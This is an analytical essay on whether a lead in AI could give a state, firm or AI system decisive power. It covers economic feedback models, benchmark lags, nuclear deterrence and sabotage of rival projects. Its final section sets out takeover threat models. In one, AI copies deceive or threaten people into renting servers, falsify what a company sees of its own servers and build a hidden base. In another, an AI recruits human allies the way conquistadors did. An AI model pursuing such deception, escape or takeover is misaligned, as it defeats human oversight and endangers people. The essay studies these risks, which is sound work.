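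Funding is a good reason to treat firms and governments differently. A firm that keeps its best technology to itself gives up the income from selling it, while its competitors spend theirs on more chips and researchers. When AI is making the economy grow very quickly, the investors who can afford the largest project this year may not be able to afford it in three years. A government can tax the whole economy and spend the revenue on a secret project, so growth elsewhere helps fund the project.

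A firm can avoid some of this problem by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, as companies already do with search engines. Even so, the firm would need to become very large before it could fight the rest of the world, and its own government could tax it, regulate it or take it over long before then.

Kokotajlo replied that the firm might take over the government instead. He imagined a corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than going to war with the United States. He also usually imagined that AI systems the corporation had built or bought had already taken over the corporation.

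Capturing a state greatly reduces the power a firm needs at the start. If a side needs twice its opponents' power to prevail, a firm with 10 of the world's 100 units of power cannot dominate the other 90. If it gains control of a state with 60, it has 70 against 30, enough to dominate everyone else. To capture the state, the firm needs an advantage in influencing one government, which a lead over other AI laboratories may or may not provide. Christiano's objection therefore applies to a firm that stays separate from any state, but it offers little reassurance about a firm that captures one.

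### When a lead grows by itself

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organization RAND, used an economic model instead of a historical analogy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any work a human can, would fade and when it would grow until the follower could no longer catch up. Sytsma calls the second situation a *decisive economic advantage*.

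The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

- The **technology gap** changes with its own size and with the deployment gap. It normally shrinks as knowledge spreads, but it grows by itself if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. It also grows when the leader uses more AI than the follower and learns from using it.
- The **deployment gap** widens when the leader's AI is better, because better AI is useful in more places. It narrows as the follower adopts the technology, and a shortage of hardware holds it back.
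- The **hardware gap** widens when the leader is richer and invests some of the extra income in chips and data centers. It narrows as the follower builds its own.
- The **income gap** is a weighted sum of the others, with 30 percent of the weight on capital and 70 percent on technology and deployment together.

The leader also has a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. Once it fades, the outcome depends on whether the forces that widen the gaps are stronger than those that close them.

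Sytsma finds two routes to lasting dominance. The first is an *intelligence explosion*, in which a technological lead produces a larger one. The second is accumulation, which can work even if knowledge spreads to the follower and no AI improves itself. The leader deploys more AI, learns from it, makes better AI and so deploys even more. When hardware is scarce, the leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, improve it and earn still more.

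Even weak links in such a loop can widen the gaps. Suppose that hardware is plentiful, and that the technology gap and the deployment gap would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if neither affected the other. Both gaps will grow if the effect of deployment on technology, multiplied by the effect of technology on deployment, exceeds 0.04 (0.2 times 0.2), so two effects of just over 0.2 each are enough. Sytsma lets both effects range from 0 to 1, and he acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for either.

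He ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital moved either quickly or slowly to wherever it was most productive. In some runs the two economies were heading back to parity, while in others the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | Runs that converge, fast / slow capital | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap, fast / slow capital |
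|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

Making the head start eight times as long barely affects whether the economies converge, though it does affect how far apart they get in 20 years. The model therefore has no minimum lead that secures dominance. If the feedback is strong enough, any lead grows, and if it is too weak, even a two-year head start fades. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years but had not reached 100-fold. The leader was by then only about 30 percent richer on average, which few people would call dominance.

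The percentages depend partly on the range Sytsma chose for one parameter, so they should not be read as probabilities. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on reinvesting income in hardware, and only 2 depended on learning from deployment alone. Sytsma drew the parameter for the technology gap's effect on itself evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, and five-eighths of the range is positive. He derived the maximum by assuming, among other things, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up is unavailable to the follower. A lower maximum would have produced fewer extreme outcomes.

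His results on catching up depend less on how often each route occurs. He tested a follower that acted once the leader was five times as rich, using measures such as controls on advanced chips and supply chains to slow the leader's research and hardware growth. Among runs that would otherwise have ended in a 100-fold gap, medium-strength measures prevented it in 67.5 percent of those without an intelligence explosion, but only 6.2 percent of those with one. The strongest measures raised the second figure to only 11.5 percent. Acting earlier helped more, so a follower that waits for clear proof that it is falling behind may act too late.

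The model leaves out many factors that could help a follower, such as alliances. It also keeps its parameters constant, although imitation might become easier as the gap widens. Finally, it assumes that AI does what its operators want, so it cannot show whether the leading country would keep control of its own systems.

Sytsma does not claim that a decisive economic advantage amounts to a decisive strategic one. A leader with 100 times the follower's income could spend a tenth of it on hardware every year, or ten times the follower's entire economy, and that would buy formidable military power. But the American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, and the United States cannot simply dictate to a country that has nuclear weapons. An economic lead can help an actor gain the power needed for domination, but even a very large lead may not be enough.

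### Leads in late 2026

The measured gaps among top AI developers are small and change quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that on October 23, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was second with 55, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53.

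Six weeks later, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of the change may come from differences in the tests between versions of the index. But a ranking that can shift this much in six weeks is poor evidence that anyone has a lasting lead.

Kimi is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download and run it. The lag between closed models and open-weight ones shows how soon a capability that one company controls becomes available to everybody. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with a different index from Artificial Analysis, designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was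 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

Other tests give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on its capabilities index. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which bears more directly on strategic power. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

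Kokotajlo originally guessed that a lead of 30 years at the pace of industrial progress would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage. By that standard, a lag of 93 days falls slightly short even on generous assumptions. It would correspond to about 25 industrial years if AI progress were 100 times as fast as industrial progress, and to two and a half if AI progress were 10 times as fast. The 177 days for Ergo would correspond to 48 years or to five. Nobody has established which multiple applies, and Kokotajlo's guess is itself uncertain. The figures suggest only that today's gaps would have to grow, or progress would have to become extremely fast, before his argument applied.

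A benchmark lag also measures only the technology gap in Sytsma's model. Two countries could have equally good AI models while one had ten times the computing power and could run ten times as many copies. Downloading a model closes the technology gap but not the gap in computing power, so the lags may understate how far behind a follower is.

But a follower can do damage without catching up to the leader. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. A leader that remains vulnerable to attacks by weaker rivals may struggle to dominate them completely.

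The lags also cover only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If one developer's research sped up much more than everyone else's, its lead could grow for months before the public saw it.

METR, an independent AI evaluator, had staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

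If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, its lead would be widening fast. A developer that starts three months ahead and improves twice as fast as its rival is 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. The lag of open-weight models has not grown like this. The previous Kimi model was 95 days behind when it came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. Across all developers, METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4, which suggests that Anthropic's rivals have accelerated too, though perhaps by less. METR also considered two less dramatic explanations for the difference. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

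The speed-up could still give one company a lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of better AI, less than a year away. Whether that would give one company a decisive strategic advantage depends on how much of what it learned reached its competitors. A company that kept its methods secret could pull ahead, but if they spread quickly, its competitors would accelerate too.

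Anthropic is already keeping some ideas secret. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In Kokotajlo's terms, these are hoarded ideas, and their effect cannot show up in public benchmarks until Anthropic releases a model that benefits from them.

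## Could a lead in AI overcome nuclear deterrence, coalitions and sabotage?

A lead in AI gives a state a decisive strategic advantage only if the state can turn it into military power that its nuclear-armed rivals cannot counter. The state would have to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons or defend itself against them. Either would require it to build and deploy large numbers of AI-designed systems before its rivals caught up, joined forces or attacked its AI project. Experts disagree about whether AI could make this possible, but a rival that believes it could may have a reason to attack first.

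### Second-strike forces

A country has a *second-strike capability* if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's best attempt to destroy them. Nuclear powers protect this ability by keeping weapons on platforms such as submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft, which an enemy cannot easily find or hit all at once. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a Cold War superpower that attacked the other could expect a second strike to destroy it.

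Nuclear forces can protect even a very weak country. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in his essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now an invader would risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

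Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent nuclear retaliation as well. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, which means an advantage sufficient to achieve complete world domination.

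### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would give its owner this kind of monopoly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

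Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, and if AI improved explosively, a few months might be enough. He thinks the leader could even eliminate a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

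*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes how submarines could lose their protection. In its scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so the next decade brings a century's worth. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what the navy would have expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

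Aschenbrenner's two examples, the Gulf War and an Iranian missile attack on Israel, are weak evidence for the nuclear part of his argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the attack on Israel, the defenders intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles, which was an excellent result against conventional warheads. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 percent could have destroyed three cities. A leader in AI that wants to dominate a nuclear power needs a nearly perfect first strike or defense.

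### Countermeasures

Fearon doubts that anyone could be confident that such a strike would work. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together the first time, because nobody can rehearse the strike under real conditions. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that every step succeeds is about 37 percent. A good plan could tolerate some failures, but the leader would have to know how many, and Fearon does not see how AI could estimate this reliably. Hacking the enemy's command systems might disable its weapons only for a while, so the leader would still have to destroy them or overthrow the enemy's government.

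The leader's rivals would also respond. They could deploy decoys or hide weapons in the oceans or in space. They might smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon points out that Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop, apparently in part because it was worried about American defenses.

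For any countermeasure, one can imagine an AI that defeats it. Fearon thinks arguing this way makes useful discussion impossible, because if an AI could do everything physics allows, the only sensible policy for governments would be to destroy all work on it. He does accept that deterrence could fail if one side were the first to gain effective mind control over particular people through AI.

New weapons must also be built and put into service. A drone swarm designed by an AI would still have to be manufactured, and deploying it would take thousands of decisions by people and organizations that want different things. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends less on the technology than on how well the armed forces absorb it. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will automate the factories too. That would remove much of the delay, but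 somebody has to build the first robot factories with today's industry, and rivals may notice.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair reply to Fearon, but it also undermines Aschenbrenner's confidence that the strike would work. Fearon's argument is more convincing if AI improves familiar weapons than if it discovers something nobody has thought of.

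To dominate the world, the leader would have to overcome every other nuclear power. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so if the leader is one of them, it faces up to eight others. If it had a 95 percent chance of disarming each one, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of disarming all eight would be only 66 percent. It would also have to strike them at nearly the same time, since an attack on one would alarm the rest. Some of the eight might be allies that would never fight the leader, but they could still block complete domination.

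### Rivals one step behind

An AI that could defeat every army in the world today might not defeat rivals whose own AI was nearly as good. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI* with numbered levels of AI capability. To dominate its rivals, the leader may need to reach level 30 while they are still at level 15. The philosophers write that people who want to race seem to imagine that AI at some level will dominate AI at the level just below.

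They doubt that rivals would fall so far behind. Pushing the frontier forward may get harder, while followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. States could also steal the leader's model. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest protects against top-priority operations by well-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. The leader would also have to keep control of its own AI. An intelligence explosion could greatly increase its lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI, in which case no human actor would have a decisive strategic advantage.

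The weak point in this argument is that the time AI takes to advance one level can vary. If AI went from level 15 to level 30 in a month, a rival one month behind would be 15 levels behind. Theft may not close the gap if the thief doesn't have enough chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their arguments are not conclusive.

These doubts are part of their larger argument that states should not race to build AGI. The table gives one state's payoffs in their model, and its rival's payoffs are symmetrical. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

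| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

Supporters of racing see a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race increases the risk of catastrophe. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

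But even with the numbers in their revised table, racing gives a state the same payoff as holding back if its rival holds back, and a better one if its rival races. Any reason to hold back therefore has to come from their further claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. They support this by arguing that there was no real race in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and many developers were still publishing their models' weights.

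### Sabotage and preventive war

A state might attack a rival's AI project without knowing whether the project could ever lead to world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so it should expect them to disable the project before either happens.

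The attacks could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with its training data, its model or its chips.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles destroy the data center.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centers above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, put large data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They also oppose a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence,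 because satellites could easily spot the facility and China would not wait for the project to succeed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this deterrence worth studying but fragile. Chips and algorithms will keep improving, so developers may eventually no longer need the huge data centers that are easiest to attack. Sabotage would then only have delayed superintelligence. If AI also helped projects defend themselves against hackers and spies, rivals would be left with missiles, and a rival might fire on a data center because of a false report. Deterrence also requires each government to believe that the others are ready to attack, and a single government that fails to understand this could start a war.

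Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that governments would go as far as attacking a rival's AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

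Rendall and colleagues see three risks in an AI race: that one's own country loses, that war breaks out, and that people lose control of the AI, which would be a disaster for the winner too. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would reduce the risk of losing control, because the United States could use part of that lead to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, that the United States could impose safety rules on China without sacrificing too much, and that the American government would want such rules.

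They recommend that the United States avoid provoking a race, since China doesn't yet appear to be running one. This advice depends on evidence about China that comes largely from its public statements and actions, which might look much the same if it had a secret project. Their other main proposal, sharing AI safety research, depends less on that evidence, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

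If Fearon is right and governments believe him, they have much less reason to sabotage one another's projects, because a rival's lead would not threaten their survival. Governments that wrongly believe Aschenbrenner might start a war over an advantage nobody would gain. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike first.

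### Can a leader reassure its rivals?

The leader could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy their sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. In the paper's model, a rival must choose between fighting a damaging war now and risking a worse outcome later.

Suppose that war would do the rival 30 units of harm and domination would do it 100. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30 percent. Suppose it sees a 70 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 70 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 39 percent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last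 figure to 50 percent, the chance of domination falls to about 25 percent, and the rival waits.

If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same reassurance would leave the chance at 50 percent and fail. Patell and Guest likewise conclude that restraint in general is hard to make credible when a rival is sure of the outcome, and more feasible when the rival has realistic doubts.

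A state's promise not to dominate others is not enough to reassure them, because an aggressive state could make the same promise. A large sacrifice made in advance does not help much either, since an aggressive state would gladly make it to avoid being attacked before it was ready. The state must instead face a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise and is at least as large as its gain from domination. Public disgrace is unlikely to be enough for a country that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. A restrained government may also be replaced by an aggressive one, or become aggressive itself once domination is within reach.

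Patell and Guest therefore consider more radical measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. But a state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force, or use its AI to design new weapons without such limits. Rivals would also have to check that it had no secret data centers, which might require intrusive inspections. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today, and they do not claim that it should.

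### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's fifth chapter, describes two ways the United States might have used its monopoly to create a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union and, if necessary, destroyed the Soviets' ability to develop a bomb. Or it could have used its position to bring about a world government that controlled all nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive nuclear war, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann.

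The nuclear monopoly gave the United States great influence but did not make other countries obey it. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. The Americans had few bombs at first and had to deliver each one by aircraft. Being the only country with the technology did not immediately give the United States the power to dominate, which supports Fearon's point about the work of putting new weapons into service.

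A first strike might also have meant bombing some twenty Soviet cities, with enormous loss of life and at great expense, perhaps without public support. The United States tried a gentler approach in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which it would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could then outvote him, and the plan collapsed. The essay *Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of early proposals for international control to both Stalin's distrust and a lack of American interest.

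The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb rather than starting a war. That is mildly reassuring about the risk of preventive war over AI, but the Soviet Union had no good way to destroy the American program, whereas China and the United States could each strike the other's data centers today.

Bostrom expected an AI to be less hesitant than the United States was, partly because it would be a single agent with no factions to fear and might accept much more risk than people do. An AI whose goal benefits in exact proportion to its resources would bet everything on doubling them at any odds better than even. It would make the same bet for a gain of only 10 percent if its chance of success was at least 91 percent.

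Bostrom also pointed to cost. An AI, or a state that controlled one, might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

The points about risk and factions are uncertain because they depend on how the AI is built. Its goals might give it little use for more resources, and copies with different instructions might form factions of their own. The point about the harm done in taking over is stronger, and it also applies to people. American leaders would have had fewer moral and political objections to domination in 1946 if it had been bloodless, so their restraint is weak evidence that a government with superintelligence would hold back.

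### A contest within humanity

The concept of prepotence doesn't cover this contest, because its definition treats humanity as one side. Under that definition Russians and Americans already agree, so whether Russian submarines could deter an American attack is irrelevant.

Nuclear deterrence also works differently against an AI that nobody controls. A government fears a second strike because it could lose its cities. An AI with copies around the world might lose only computers, and many of those would be in places where people live, so humans would have to bomb their own populations to carry out the threat.

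A race can also end with no state winning. Two countries might each remain too strong for the other to dominate, while both deploy AI they cannot control. Neither would have a decisive strategic advantage, but their AI systems could be prepotent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the drive for a monopoly could give "the final victory not to any state, but to the AIs themselves". The concept of prepotence describes that outcome well, but it doesn't explain why governments would risk it. Each might fear what the other would do with a lead, and so deploy a system that a united humanity would reject.

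## What would a misaligned AI need in order to take over?

A misaligned AI could take over without being able to defeat a united humanity, because it would only have to overcome those who resisted. It could also draw much of its strength from human allies. But it might have to hold off rival AI systems, and it would have to keep its hardware running, which today takes the work of a great many people.

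### Strength in numbers

Bostrom and others who argued that AI could defeat everyone usually imagined a superintelligence that invented new weapons and made plans no human could foresee. Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes in 2022 that AI of roughly human ability could also defeat everyone, because so many copies could run at once.

His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts the arrival of human-level AI partly by comparing computers with the brain. Suppose the first such system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and uses 10¹⁴ operations a second when it runs. The amount of computation used to train it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so its owner could run 300 million copies for a year each.

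That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks the copies could soon number in the billions, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions about compute. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training compute, the number falls to about 30 million. Hardware that finished the training in three months could run more than a billion copies at once, using Karnofsky's figure. Even 30 million skilled workers would be a formidable force, but a headcount may overstate their strength, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and can't do physical work themselves.

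Karnofsky expects the copies to make up for their lack of bodies by working through people and machines. They would start on servers that humans own and could shut down. They would therefore first need what he calls a headquarters, a place where nobody would interfere with them. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, so that the headquarters officially belonged to humans. They might also falsify what a company saw of its own servers, so that normal work appeared to be going on. From there they could make money, design weapons and build robots until they were ready to fight.

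He thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could rent computing power and make copies of itself. He describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

Most of this plan works only if people don't notice it or don't act. Karnofsky acknowledges that if everyone had agreed at the outset to stop the copies, they could have cut the power to the few places that housed most of the servers. His numbers show that AI could grow strong enough to defeat all of humanity if people let it. They are better evidence that AI could take over a divided world than that it could defeat a united one without first building up its strength. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it.

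### Would an unstoppable change kill everyone?

Critch and Krueger think that superior research and engineering, fast self-replication, and skill at social influence could make an AI prepotent. In their view, an AI can be prepotent without conquering anyone.

They think such abilities are possible in principle because nothing in evolution required humans to be the best possible controllers of their environment. They also quote Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This is a good argument that humans can be surpassed, but we can't tell from it how hard that would be.

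Their Human Fragility Argument is that most unstoppable changes to the Earth would be fatal, because people need many conditions to hold at once to survive. Suppose there are 20 such conditions, and a prepotent AI has a 5 percent chance of ruining each. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one condition fails is about 64 percent. If careful design cut each risk to half a percent, that chance would fall to about 10 percent.

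But the risks are probably not independent. An AI that meant to keep people alive would look after the air, the water and the temperature together, while an indifferent one would protect none of them. So the number of conditions people need to survive matters less than whether the AI has any reason to preserve them.

A 2025 study by RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined how hard it would be to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician then tried to prove it wrong. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill people and asked only whether it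 could succeed, and they counted nothing short of the death of every human. They looked at three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** The team judged this a plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
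- **Climate change.** People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans make each year, would leave them nowhere to live.

The finding on greenhouse gases supports Critch and Krueger, since it means that an industry smaller than today's plastics industry could end human life by releasing certain gases. Yet Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, and the Human Fragility Argument is largely about accidents. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Critch and Krueger assume a change that nobody can stop, while the RAND team studied three known threats in a world where people would still be trying to survive and respond. The team's results cast more doubt on a quick extermination than on the slow poisoning of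 the planet by machines that people no longer control.

Extinction is also a much higher threshold than takeover, though public debate often treats them as the same. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or loss of control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but they may be estimating the probability of different events.

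### Conquest with local help

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to the RAND study, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory adds that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to bring about extinction, for example by ordering some people to make weapons for use against the rest.

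The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had already been fighting in the country for four days. Germany also threatened to bomb other cities. A few deaths were enough because people could see that many more would follow. An AI would need an equally believable threat, and probably some way of enforcing its orders on the ground.

A misaligned AI might find some of what it needs among humans. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that the Spanish conquests show a tiny force can defeat an empire without a huge technological advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. He also defeated a larger Spanish force that had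 come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his own. In 1520 the people of the capital rose up and drove him out with heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule, and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca Empire in 1532, just as a civil war was ending. He seized the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him, and later killed him. He also allied with Inca generals to take the capital. The Spanish then governed through puppet rulers while they put down rebellions, and did not fully control the region until 1572.

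Kokotajlo argued that an AI starting out in a laboratory could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined, and so would not need godlike technology. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can "start small and scale up". An AI might begin as the adviser to one side in a human conflict and end up as the real ruler of the winning side.

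Disease is the most serious objection. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, calls the smallpox outbreak during the siege of Tenochtitlan the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle et al., 2002) puts the deaths from that epidemic at 5 to 8 million. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, smallpox killed Aztec leaders as well as soldiers, and it reached the Inca Empire before the Spanish did.

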